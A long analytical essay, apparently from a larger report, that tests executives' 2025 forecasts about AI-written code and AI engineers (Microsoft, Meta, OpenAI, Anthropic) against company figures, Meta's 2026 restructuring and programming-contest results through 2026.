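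In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Judson Althoff, Microsoft's chief commercial officer, had said in an internal presentation that AI generated 35% of the code for new products. This is above the 30% at the top of Nadella's range, but the difference could come entirely from counting only code for new products. They contain little old code, and engineers starting from nothing can choose languages and tools that suit AI.

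### Scott's forecast of 95% by 2030

Scott's forecast has the most distant deadline in the table. He made it on an episode of the 20VC podcast released on 31 March 2025, three weeks after Amodei predicted 90% within three to six months. Slashdot's *95% of Code Will Be AI-Generated Within Five Years, Microsoft CTO Says* gives a five-year period, which would end in late March 2030. TechSpot gave the deadline as "by 2030", a difference of only a few months.

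Scott said his forecast "doesn't mean that the AI is doing the software engineering job" and that authorship would still be human. He expected programmers to move from being an "input master", skilled in programming languages, to a "prompt master" who directs AI systems. He was distinguishing between writing code and deciding what it should accomplish. Garman had made much the same distinction nine months earlier but did not give a number.

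Scott also named poor memory as an obstacle, which made working with the AI systems of early 2025 "awfully transactional". Programmers had to supply the background again with each new request. Agents can now work for much longer on one task, but background knowledge remains a problem. Amazon's retail teams, for example, found that they had to write it down for their agents.

ITPro reported the forecast as covering "all code", and two readings are worth testing:

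- AI generates 95% of the new code at Microsoft or at a similar large technology company.
- AI generates 95% of the new code that professional programmers produce everywhere.

Scott gave no sign that he meant a third possibility, that AI would have written 95% of all existing code. Even if AI wrote all the new code, that would require 19 new lines for every old line kept.

If Scott's forecast is read as applying to companies, Google's figures suggest it may have been too cautious. In October 2024, AI generated about one line of Google's new code for every three that people wrote. By April 2026 the ratio was three to one, a ninefold increase in 18 months. If the ratio kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 19 to one, or a 95% share for AI, after about another 15 months, in mid-2027.

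This is a rough extrapolation from a series of figures calculated by an undisclosed method, and the last few percent may be the hardest to automate. Garman said in June 2026 that people at Amazon still wrote most of certain kinds of code, and a company may require people to write the code for some sensitive systems. But the AI-written share could grow at less than half its previous rate and still reach Scott's forecast of 95% by 2030.

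Scott's forecast is much harder to meet if it refers to the whole industry, because a 95% average requires nearly every organization to change. If organizations that produce a fifth of the world's new code were still at 70%, everyone else could stop writing code by hand and the average would reach only 94%. Hospitals, banks and small firms would have to change almost as completely as Google. Counting lines makes the forecast easier to meet, because it gives more weight to whoever produces more of them, and heavy users of agents produce a great many.

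Programmers' expectations are roughly in line with his date. EconoTimes reported that respondents to a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, expected AI to generate or significantly assist an average of 55% of their code in 2026 and 65% in 2027. If the share kept rising by ten points a year, it would reach 95% in 2030. This is weak support for his forecast, because "significantly assist" is looser than "generate", everyone in the survey already used AI at work, and programmers are not necessarily better than executives at predicting AI.

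If AI still wrote less than about 80% of the code at the leading companies at the start of 2029, that would be strong evidence against Scott's forecast on either reading. So would a return to human-written code after failures or security problems in AI-written software. Shares above 95% at several large companies, measured on merged code by a published method, would confirm the company reading. Confirming the industry reading would also require evidence from organizations that do not build or sell AI.

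Even if AI writes 95% of code by 2030, Scott's claim about authorship could still be wrong. It would be wrong if AI systems chose what to build, designed it and released it, with people giving only general goals or a formal sign-off. DeepMind's figures support Scott so far, since AI wrote most of the production code there while people steered or contributed to about 88% of the changes. They would no longer support his claim about who does the engineering if people were steering only a fifth of the changes in 2030.

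## Mark Zuckerberg of Meta: an AI mid-level engineer in 2025

Zuckerberg made his best-known forecast in January 2025 on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*. Rogan had raised the fear that AI would make people obsolete and mentioned that AI systems were learning to code. According to Nolan (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*, Zuckerberg replied that "probably in 2025" Meta and the other companies working on the problem would have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". He expected it to be very expensive at first and more efficient later. Over time, he said, much of the code in Meta's apps and AI systems would be built "by AI engineers instead of people engineers".

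He then softened this, according to Speak's *#2255*, an automatic transcript of the episode, saying he thought AI would "augment" the people working on the code and free them to be more creative. When Rogan asked about jobs, Zuckerberg said it was "too early to know exactly how it plays out" and compared the situation with farming, which once employed most people and now employs about 2%. The others, he said, moved into different work or gained leisure. The comparison is encouraging for society as a whole but less so for programmers, since nearly everyone left farming.

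Zuckerberg gave a date only for having an AI engineer. A company could have one without deploying it widely, and even wide deployment might not replace anyone. Nolan accurately reported the forecast as a claim about what AI would soon be able to do. ITPro's suggestion that Meta could start replacing engineers in 2025 had some basis in Zuckerberg's phrase "instead of people engineers", but he gave no date for that part.

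He was more careful with investors on 29 January. He told them 2025 would be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an agent with the coding and problem-solving abilities of "a good mid-level engineer", according to the transcript in *Zuckerberg says he's focused on growing Facebook's 'cultural influence'* (Steiner, 2025). He did not expect one to be "extremely widely deployed" that year, but predicted "a much more dramatic change in '26 and beyond". He said Meta would use the agent for its own research and products, and that there might be a market for it "down the road".

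### The April forecasts about Llama

Zuckerberg's two forecasts of 29 April were about Meta's Llama models. At LlamaCon, Meta's conference for AI developers, Nadella gave his estimate for Microsoft and asked about Meta. GeekWire reported that Zuckerberg had no comparable number, which left his forecast without a public starting point. He described a project to build an AI engineer that would advance Llama, and said that AI would do "maybe half the development" within a year. In the clip published with The Manila Times' *Meta & Microsoft CEOs discuss AI overtaking software creation* (2025), he says this directly after mentioning Llama, so "the development" almost certainly means Llama's. However, the newspaper's summary referred to half of Meta's software development, and Business Today's *Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) reported that AI would write 50% of Meta's code.

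Titles and headlines also broadened Zuckerberg's forecast to Patel. He said that in 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts". He had just described coding and research agents built to advance "Llama research specifically". Engadget quoted "these efforts" correctly, but its headline, *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code*, was about the whole company, as was Patel's episode title. The company-wide claim is much larger. Meta had more than 74,000 employees at the time and ran Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, whose code has to keep working for billions of people. Researchers write many short-lived experiments, which are easier to hand over to an agent.

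Zuckerberg said the agent would take a goal, run tests, find problems and write "higher quality code than the average very good person on the team", which is a higher standard than a mid-level engineer. But he did not expect faster coding to speed up everything else. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, he told Patel about an earlier project to automate experiments in Meta's advertising system. The staff already had more good ideas than they could test, because each test needed computing power and hundreds of thousands or millions of users. An AI that proposed more experiments would be useless until its ideas were better than the ones people were already testing.

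### Whether the goalposts moved

In January 2025, Zuckerberg made a prediction about that year, and in April he made one about 2026. In July 2026, he told staff to expect larger benefits in another three to six months. These statements are mostly about different things, although together they look like one forecast being pushed back as each deadline approached.

In January 2025 Zuckerberg predicted what AI would be able to do, and in April he predicted how much of Llama's development it would do. He had already told Rogan that AI would eventually write a lot of Meta's code, so in April he was adding a date to that prediction rather than revising an earlier date. With 11 months of 2025 remaining, he had also told investors not to expect wide deployment that year, so that caveat can't have been an excuse for a missed deadline.

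However, his wording weakened during January. He told Rogan that companies would "have" an AI engineer that year, but told investors only that building one would become possible. If the technology had existed at the end of 2025 but nobody had used it to build a working AI engineer, he would have been right on the investor call and wrong on the podcast. The podcast version is the fairer test because it is stricter and far more people heard it. The July 2026 remark was a postponement, but it concerned the returns on a reorganization that Meta had planned the previous winter.

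### What a mid-level engineer does

A mid-level engineer usually has a few years' experience and is given a goal rather than a list of tasks. Suppose a manager asks for a feature that lets Instagram users hide comments containing words they choose. The engineer finds out which systems handle comments, asks the teams that run them about any limits, and picks a design. The engineer then goes through several rounds of writing code, testing it and answering reviewers' objections, before releasing the feature to a small share of users and watching for faults. The project might take two weeks and require an hour or two of a senior colleague's time.

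A reasonable test is whether an AI system, given a goal of that size in a large existing codebase, usually delivers a working, merged change with no more help than a person would need. Ordinary code review should not count against the system, but needing someone to split the project into pieces and check each one before it can continue should, because that person is then doing much of the mid-level engineer's job.

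Zuckerberg's words also allow a less demanding reading. "Effectively", "a sort of" and "that can write code" are loose phrases, and he spoke to investors of coding and problem-solving abilities. On that reading, an agent would fulfill the prediction if it could solve most of the coding problems a mid-level engineer faces, even if a person chose the problems, supplied the background and handled the release.

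The best agents probably passed the easier test by the end of 2025, but only barely. Late in the year, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had about an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from under two hours to more than 20.

The same evaluation suggests that Opus 4.5 would have failed the test of the whole job. Two weeks is about 80 working hours, roughly 16 times as long as the tasks Opus 4.5 completed half the time. At an 80% success rate, METR put the task length at under half an hour. METR's tasks were also tidier than most work at a company, with clear goals and automatic scoring. A fair test would allow for some failures, since human engineers also fail at some two-week projects, but the gap was too wide for that allowance to change the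 result.

Agents have come much closer since then. In late 2026, Orosz described in *The Pulse* experiments at Anthropic and the software company Linear in which agents fixed bugs and cleaned up old code automatically. He wrote that the results were better than anyone might have expected in the recent past, though the code still needed review before merging. How much steering agents need is a better test of whether they match a mid-level engineer than whether their code needs review. DeepMind's October 2026 figure is discouraging on this point, since people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes. A mid-level engineer would be expected to need help far less often, though the 88% may include very small corrections.

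Zuckerberg also predicted that "we at Meta" would have such an AI, and that part of the forecast did worse. Two people who had used Metamate, Meta's internal coding tool, told Fortune (2024) that it relied partly on OpenAI's GPT-4 during 2024. When Meta's executives planned their reorganization in early 2026, the coding tool that excited them was Anthropic's Claude Code. Meta didn't release its first AI coding agent for outside customers, Muse Code, until August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta takes on Anthropic and OpenAI with its first AI coding agent* (2026). Meta may still have had its own agent in 2025, since Zuckerberg told Patel the company was developing several for internal use. But if Meta had built the equivalent of a mid-level engineer, its executives would have had less reason to look to a competitor's tool.

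### Meta's output per engineer

Meta gave its first substantial productivity figures in January 2026, a month after the 2025 deadline. Chief financial officer Susan Li told investors on a call that output per engineer had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025. According to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), most of the growth came from coding agents, whose use had jumped in the final quarter. The output of "power users" of AI coding tools had risen 80% in a year. Zuckerberg said on the same call that Meta was "starting to see agents really work", which suggests that the company may not have had an AI mid-level engineer in 2025.

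Li did not define output. If Meta counts merged changes, the figure has the same weakness as counting lines of code. The 80% is even harder to interpret, because the engineers who use AI most may do the work that suits it best, or may have been improving quickly anyway. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) noted that Meta was under pressure to justify its AI spending.

Even at face value, 30% is far less than widespread AI engineers would produce. If each of Meta's engineers had worked alongside one AI engineer of equal ability, output per human engineer would have roughly doubled. The figure shows that Meta was still far from replacing its mid-level engineers at the end of 2025. It doesn't refute the Rogan forecast, because Zuckerberg had warned that the system would be expensive and not widely deployed that year.

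Later figures, which Reuters obtained from inside Meta, showed much more code but a smaller rise in finished features. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, set out the year-on-year changes:

| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
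| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Staff time spent resolving incidents | +70% |

The first two rows come from an internal post in early June 2026 by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. Internal code changes had more than tripled, while changes that reached users had grown by about a third. Some of the internal work was presumably never meant to reach users directly, so the gap is not all waste, and infrastructure improvements may take months to help anyone. But the gap resembles the problem Zuckerberg had described to Patel, in which producing more of one thing ran into a shortage of another.

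The incident figures are weaker evidence against AI-written code than they seem. Incidents grew about as fast as user-facing changes, so the number of incidents per change stayed nearly the same. The time spent on each incident rose by about a fifth (1.70 ÷ 1.40). Engineers may have found it harder to repair code they had not written, but Meta was also moving experienced people off their teams that spring. Orosz spoke to teams that had lost engineers with critical knowledge of their systems.

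### Targets for AI-written code

Meta's internal targets are the closest thing to public evidence about the April 2025 forecasts. TechSpot reported that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups in the fourth quarter of 2025, and that for the first half of 2026 it wanted 65% of engineers on some teams to use AI to write more than 75% of their committed code.

A team could meet the 2026 target and still fall short of Zuckerberg's forecast that AI would write "most of the code." Suppose all its engineers commit equal amounts of code, 65% of them get just over 75% of theirs from AI, and the rest use none. AI's share is then 0.65 × 0.75, or about 49%. If the heavy users each commit twice as much as the others, the share rises to about 59%. The remaining engineers would probably use some AI too, so a team that met the target would most likely get more than half its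 code from AI.

These are targets, though, and Meta has not published the share of code that AI writes on the teams building its AI models. Meta also rebuilt its AI program during 2025, and its newer model is Muse Spark, not Llama. If the forecasts apply to the teams that now build its models, the forecast that AI would write most of the code had probably come true by October 2026, judging by how widely comparable companies were using agents by then. The forecast that AI would do half the development by April 2026 is more doubtful, because development includes deciding what to try and working out why an experiment failed.

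Even if Meta had published the share of its code written by AI, that figure would have been weak support for the forecasts once the company had set targets for it. Zuckerberg runs the company he was making predictions about, and a target encourages unnecessary use of AI, as Amazon's leaderboards did. The share can reach 75% even if the agent is not as good as a mid-level engineer, because an engineer can work out a change alone and dictate it to the agent line by line.

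Even a mandated share gives a rough minimum for what agents can do when people are willing to put up with their faults, because no mandate could have produced 75% with the tools of 2023. How much engineers use agents when free to choose would be better evidence.

### The 2026 restructuring

In January 2026, Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up a plan that went well beyond his public predictions. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes Project OT (Organisation Transformation). Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller teams would supervise it. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60% through layoffs and transfers in May and November.

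Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of the investigation, reports that "pods" of three to five people were to replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists. At least 11 units had adopted the structure by June. Meta confirmed the project existed but said it had never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce, had excluded several major units from the most drastic scenarios, and had always considered moving people to other jobs instead of laying them off.

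The plan required much larger gains than Meta had measured. If a team loses 60% of its members, each remaining member must produce 2.5 times as much to keep output the same. In the month of the retreat, Meta was reporting that its average engineer produced 1.3 times as much as before, and its heaviest AI users 1.8 times as much. Gains of that size would allow cuts of about 23% and 44%. The executives were therefore betting that agents would improve quickly during 2026, or that small teams would work much better for other reasons. This bet is good evidence that Zuckerberg believed his forecasts about AI engineers.

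On the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November layoffs. The next day Meta laid off 10% of its employees, about 8,000 people, and moved around 7,000 others into AI work, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta’s AI agent progress is slower than expected*. Orosz reports that product and infrastructure teams lost another 20–30% of their engineers to tasks such as labeling data for AI training. Meta had also begun recording employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train its agents, and many staff feared they were training their own replacements.

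The layoffs are poor evidence that AI could do the work of those who left, because Zuckerberg had told staff that the cuts were about the cost of computing power, not AI taking over jobs. The reversal is also hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* says Meta abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short, but Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. By then, Meta faced disappointing data on agents, a staff revolt and doubts among investors.

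At a staff meeting on 2 July 2026, Zuckerberg said the agents' development over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to a recording that Reuters heard and Pixel Envy's *Meta Laid Off Staff in Favour of Agentic Coding* quoted. He added that executives had been "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code when they planned the reorganization in January and February, and that those bets "haven't come to fruition yet".

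The admission was about speed, since agents could have improved steadily from January to July 2026 and still disappointed executives who had planned on a sharp acceleration. It counts against the "much more dramatic change" he had promised investors for 2026, at least for the first half of the year, but it did not concern the end of 2025, when the Rogan forecast fell due. He told staff to expect "more significant benefits" within three to six months, or between early October 2026 and early January 2027, but did not name the products or teams that would deliver them.

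## OpenAI's leaders: the best competitive programmer by the end of 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, spoke to about three dozen students in Tokyo on 3 February 2025, according to the University of Tokyo's *UTokyo hosts OpenAI’s Sam Altman for talk event with students* (2025). Altman said that OpenAI's first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem step by step before answering, had ranked around millionth among the world's competitive programmers. A later one had ranked in the top 10,000, and o3, announced in December, had ranked 175th. He said an unreleased model ranked about 50th on an internal benchmark, "and maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year."

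By mid-March, Weil had dropped the "maybe". Business Today's *Not 2027, coding will be automated as early as* (2025) quotes him as saying on the YouTube show Overpowered that 2025 was the year AI would become "better than humans at competitive coding forever", "at least by competitive coding benchmarks". He compared it to computers overtaking people at multiplication and chess. A moment later he said AI would get "better than humans at programming forever" that year, a far larger claim if he meant it literally.

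According to Outlook Business' *AI to Surpass Human Coders by Year-End, Says OpenAI CPO Kevin Weil* (2025), the host cited a prediction from Anthropic that 99% of functional code would be automated by 2027, and asked Weil for a realistic date. Weil replied that he would be surprised if it took until 2027. He supported this with contest rankings, which are evidence for his forecast about competitive programming but not for the one about functional code. The forecast about functional code looks wrong, since even Google's latest figure for AI-generated code, from April 2026, is 75%, and its engineers still have to approve that code.

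Weil also said that ranking millionth put a model in the top 2–3% of the world's 30–40 million programmers. But most programmers never enter a contest, so a contest ranking can't show how many of them the model would beat.

### How a programming contest works

In competitive programming, contestants get a written problem that states what data their program will receive, what it must output and how long it may run. A computer then runs each program on test data the contestants haven't seen.

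Suppose a program must find the two closest numbers in a list of 200,000 within two seconds. Checking every pair takes about 20 billion comparisons, which is too slow. Sorting the list first puts the closest numbers side by side, and the program then needs only a few million steps. Problems in a world final are much harder, but contestants still win mostly by finding a clever method, and their programs are often short.

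This makes the forecast easier to check than a share of AI-written code. Nobody has to choose a denominator or work out who wrote which line, because people and AI systems attempt the same problems and a computer marks them all. It still matters which contest counts and which humans enter it. Altman's own yardstick was an internal benchmark that outsiders can't inspect, so live contests are a better test, and the forecast has two plausible readings:

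- An AI system outscores every human at a leading contest in 2025.
- By the end of 2025, AI systems beat the best humans at all the main kinds of contest.

Weil's "forever" and his comparison with chess fit the second reading better. Altman's "maybe" makes his version hard to call false on either.

### The 2025 results

AtCoder, a Japanese contest organizer, invites 12 of the world's best competitive programmers to each division of its World Tour Finals in Tokyo. The algorithm division has problems with exact answers. The heuristic division has one task with no known perfect solution, and the program with the highest score wins.

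In July 2025, OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder World Tour Finals and entered a model in the heuristic division. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025), contestants had ten hours and could resubmit every five minutes. The organizers decided the final ranking by running each contestant's last working program on new data. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked alone for all ten hours. The model beat 11 of the 12 humans and lost to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, who overtook it late in the contest. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the scores as about 1.812 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.655 trillion for the model, a margin of 9.5%.

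OpenAI did not enter the algorithm division. Its models weren't good enough that year, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

OpenAI's best result of 2025 came at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), held in Baku on 4 September, where 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. Only perfect solutions earned points, and faster teams ranked higher (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 (AiNews, 2025), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

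OpenAI said its system received the same problem file and time limit as the students, with an official judge (The Decoder, 2025). An OpenAI researcher later confirmed that the system could run its code but had no internet access (Willison, 2025). GPT-5, which was already publicly available, solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission.

Even under the same rules, an AI system can write and test many more programs in five hours than three students can. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) measured how much this can matter, using problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. A small model trained for contests scored 291 points. The same model scored 468, enough for a gold medal, when it could repeatedly generate, evaluate and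 refine different solutions.

On the first reading, the forecast came true at the ICPC, four months before the deadline. OpenAI's entry was unofficial, but it outscored every team under the contest's own marking. The forecast was false on the second reading, because the ICPC is for students. That excludes many of the best competitive programmers, and one of them had beaten OpenAI's model in Tokyo. At the 2025 IOI, five of the 330 school students competing had also outscored an OpenAI system.

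### The 2026 contests

On the second reading, the prediction came true about seven months late, when an OpenAI system won both divisions of the AtCoder finals in July 2026. Understanding AI reports that the organizers had picked a heuristic problem designed to favor humans, but Dębiak said the system "completely demolished" the humans. He guessed that people would have needed at least several more days to match its score.

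The algorithm final was just as one-sided. OpenAI's system solved all five problems for 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Under the points listed in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), 4,300 points corresponds to three solved problems, including one of the two hardest. The AI needed about three hours to solve that problem, and no human solved the other hardest one.

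Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the contest that the company's systems could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. That was January 2026, just after the prediction's deadline. His remark is the best evidence that OpenAI had not reached the top by the end of 2025 with a model it hadn't entered in any contest.

A month later, AI also outscored the best human at the IOI, this time with a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models. Ginsburg reports that it scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the top human, under the human contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. Altman had predicted first place for OpenAI, but Weil's forecast was about AI in general, so this result also counts toward it.

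Weil's forecast was off by seven months, which is a small error for a prediction that a machine would overtake every human at something. If he was talking about contests, he was right about nearly everything except the year.

### Why contest results say little about everyday software

Contest problems are unusually easy to train on. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works best when a computer can check each attempt immediately, and contest problems come with tests that allow this. Automatic marking therefore helped the forecast come true, as well as making it easy to check.

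Everyday programming rarely offers this. In the earlier example, the request for a feature that lets Instagram users hide comments containing certain words leaves open whether misspelled words should count, and whether the person who wrote a hidden comment can still see it. An engineer has to settle such questions with other people and fit the feature into a huge body of existing code. A version that passes every test can still annoy users or become hard to maintain, and these problems may take months to show.

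Altman made much the same point in Tokyo, though it received much less attention than the ranking. He told the students that a model trained by the new method "doesn't get better at everything" and that OpenAI could improve it "in certain dimensions". He also said there was "a lot of research still to get to" a coding agent.

Others who worked on these models at OpenAI also played down contests. Ahmed El-Kishky, a researcher there, said competitions were "not really an end goal in themselves" but a way to benchmark progress, according to eWeek's *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*. Ashvin Nair left OpenAI to lead model development at the coding company Cursor. According to the description of his interview in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), IOI gold "somehow didn't change the world" when a model achieved it, and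 Nair believes reinforcement learning does not generalize beyond what a model was trained on.

That view may be too strong. OpenAI has stressed that it did not train its systems specially for each contest, and GPT-5, which solved 11 of the ICPC problems, was the same model that customers used for ordinary work. Heuristic contests are also somewhat closer to real jobs. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that has entered its own agent in them, says the tasks relate to industrial problems such as logistics and factory scheduling. But in these contests someone has already decided what the program should do and written a formula to score it, which is often the hard part of such a job. Rising contest results were a reasonable sign that models were getting better at reasoning about code, but they could not show when AI would be able to do an engineer's job.

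### Agents in the workforce

Altman also made a looser prediction in a January 2025 blog post, writing that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, as Fortune (2025) reported. This came true if it means that companies gave agents real tasks. By October, 92% of OpenAI's technical staff were using its coding agent, Codex, every day, according to VentureBeat (2025). But the agents of 2025 did not hold jobs as employees do, with standing responsibilities and little supervision, so they did not join the workforce in that stricter sense.

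VentureBeat also reported that the engineers using Codex completed 70% more pull requests a week. The figure has the same weaknesses as the one Meta later gave for its power users, and agents may also have split the work into smaller pull requests.

In June 2025, Altman compared AI to an intern who could work for a couple of hours. Osmonbekov's *Call us whatever the hell you want* (2026) quotes him as saying that at some point it would be like "an experienced software engineer that can work for a couple of days". He gave no date. OpenAI reached that length of task about 15 months later, when its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

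OpenAI still called the system an intern, although the tasks had grown from hours to days. The word fits because people have to define the tasks and direct the work, whereas an experienced engineer can start from a vague goal. People also still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Altman's comparison combined progress in how long an AI system can work with progress in how much judgment it can exercise, and the evidence is much better for the first.

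Customers are giving agents longer tasks too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used records of Codex use and found a nearly tenfold rise during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users who had requested at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours. The figure reflects what people thought worth trying, since it counts requests and doesn't measure how often Codex succeeded. Most of the study's researchers worked for OpenAI, and two others were its paid contractors.

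### AI's share of OpenAI's own code

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Altman said AI was probably already writing more than half the code at many companies. The figures given for two large employers a month later were lower. Pichai put Google's share at well over 30%, and Nadella put Microsoft's at 20–30%. Small start-ups may have been well ahead of both.

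He was more guarded about OpenAI itself. At the company's developer conference in October 2025, he said that "almost all new code written at OpenAI today is written by Codex users", as quoted in Techyes' *Sam Altman* (2025). The claim is about people who use Codex, though it is easy to mishear as "written by Codex". If 92% of the technical staff use a tool every day, they will write almost all the code however much the tool contributes.

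Later statements were bolder. In January 2026, Nolan reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026) that an OpenAI researcher had AI write all of his code, which is evidence about only one person. The following month, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", according to Fortune (2026), a phrase that doesn't specify how much the model contributed.

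OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the first percentage in spring 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) reported the 80% figure from a Sequoia Capital event, where he added that it was "hard to know what percent is not" written by AI. JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%*, however, quotes him as saying that agentic tools went from writing 20% of "your code" to writing 80% during December, which sounds like a remark about programmers in general.

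A rise from 20% to 80% takes the ratio of AI-written to human-written lines from one to four up to four to one, a sixteenfold increase in a month. Google's ratio took 18 months to grow ninefold. Brockman was probably describing how keen users changed their habits once better agents arrived, since a measured average for a whole company is unlikely to change that fast. The timing is plausible, because agents had improved sharply that November. If the 20% does apply to OpenAI, Altman's October statement revealed little, since Codex users could have been writing almost all of the company's code while agents wrote only a fifth of it.

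OpenAI's September 2026 account is more useful than either percentage. OpenAI reported that researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, and that agents were succeeding more often at complex tasks. It also warned that overall research progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as these measures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

In 2026 Altman said publicly that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that he was "delighted" to have been wrong. He did not withdraw any of his claims about what AI could do. His statement is compatible with the intern comparison, since AI can do an intern's tasks without employers cutting interns, although Osmonbekov presents it as a reversal. Osmonbekov also notes that Altman and Amodei both softened their warnings about jobs while their companies were preparing to go public and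 facing a backlash against AI, so the change of tone may reflect their audience as well as the evidence.

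## Dario Amodei of Anthropic: 90% of code in three to six months

Amodei's forecast has the earliest deadline in the table. At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, he said of a world where AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

He expected AI's share of code to reach 90% between 10 June and 10 September 2025, with no hedge except "I think". He said only that AI "may" be writing "essentially all" code in twelve months, so a lower share in March 2026 would not strictly contradict him. The twelve months are more naturally counted from the day of the speech, as the three to six months are. But "and then in twelve months" could also mean twelve months after the share reaches 90%, which would put the deadline between June and September 2026.

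Some coverage soon dropped the "may" from Amodei's prediction. Fore quoted him correctly in the article, but according to the photo caption, AI would be writing all code by "this time next year". In *AI vs. Developer Jobs*, Ticong (2025) wrote that Amodei had predicted AI tools would "completely take over within a year, eliminating junior developer roles", although Amodei had not mentioned junior developers.

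That evening Amodei also said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident in a much larger forecast, that within two to four years AI models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job a person can do remotely. He allowed that the technology might instead stop improving within months, in which case people would "spend the next ten years laughing at me". He did not give a probability for the coding forecast.

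### An answer about jobs

Michael Froman, the Council's president, had asked where Amodei stood between a future in which everyone can do far more than now and one in which everyone sits on the sofa living on a universal basic income. Amodei expected a mixture. He began with comparative advantage, the economic principle that people should specialize in what they are relatively good at, even if someone else is better at everything. He gave the example of programming, where even with AI writing 90% of the code, a programmer would still have to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to existing code and judge whether the design was secure.

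Suppose a website needs a way to reset forgotten passwords. AI could write all the code, while a person decides that the emailed link should expire after an hour and that the page must not reveal who has an account. Amodei said human productivity would rise as long as such work remained for people to do.

The 90% figure therefore came in the reassuring part of his answer. He then made the alarming prediction that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems", in programming and in every other industry. Reporters who wrote about lost jobs were covering a subject he had raised, but they attached a deadline of months to it when he had given no date.

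### Whose code he meant

Amodei set no limit on "the code", and the phrase has at least three readings:

- AI writes 90% of the code at Anthropic.
- AI writes 90% of the code at companies that make heavy use of Anthropic's models.
- AI writes 90% of the code that programmers produce everywhere.

The best argument that the forecast was about Anthropic's own code is that Amodei introduced it with the phrase "what we are finding", which sounds like news from inside the company. But he can't have been reporting a share anywhere near 90%, since AI had written less than 5% of Anthropic's merged code until the Claude Code preview two weeks earlier. He was more likely describing how quickly the models were improving. He could also have been using evidence from inside Anthropic to make a prediction about code in general.

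The forecast was bold even for Anthropic alone. Going from 5% to 90% in at most six months would mean raising the ratio of AI-written to human-written lines from 1:19 to 9:1, a 171-fold increase. Google's ratio grew ninefold in 18 months. The forecast was conceivable because a single company of AI enthusiasts can change its tools in weeks.

The text gives little support to the customer reading. Later in the event, Amodei described the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's analysis of how people use Claude, so "what we are finding" could include customers' habits. But he said the index looked at the fields in which people used the model and whether it assisted or replaced them, which doesn't show how much of their code it wrote. He also didn't mention customers in his answer about programming. The reading also depends on how "heavy user" is defined. If it means a company where AI already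 writes most of the code, the forecast can hardly fail.

Taken literally, Amodei's words seem to cover everyone's code. He spoke of "the world" and "the code" in reply to a question about employment across society, then extended the argument to every industry. A listener with no inside knowledge would have taken him to mean programmers in general. On that reading, the forecast was close to impossible, because nearly every bank, hospital and government agency that writes software would have had to hand the writing to AI by September. Amodei knew how few people were ready for that, because he told the same audience that perhaps a few million grasped how big the technology could be, while everyone else thought of chatbots. But he offered this as a reason to expect a shock, so it doesn't show that he had a smaller group in mind.

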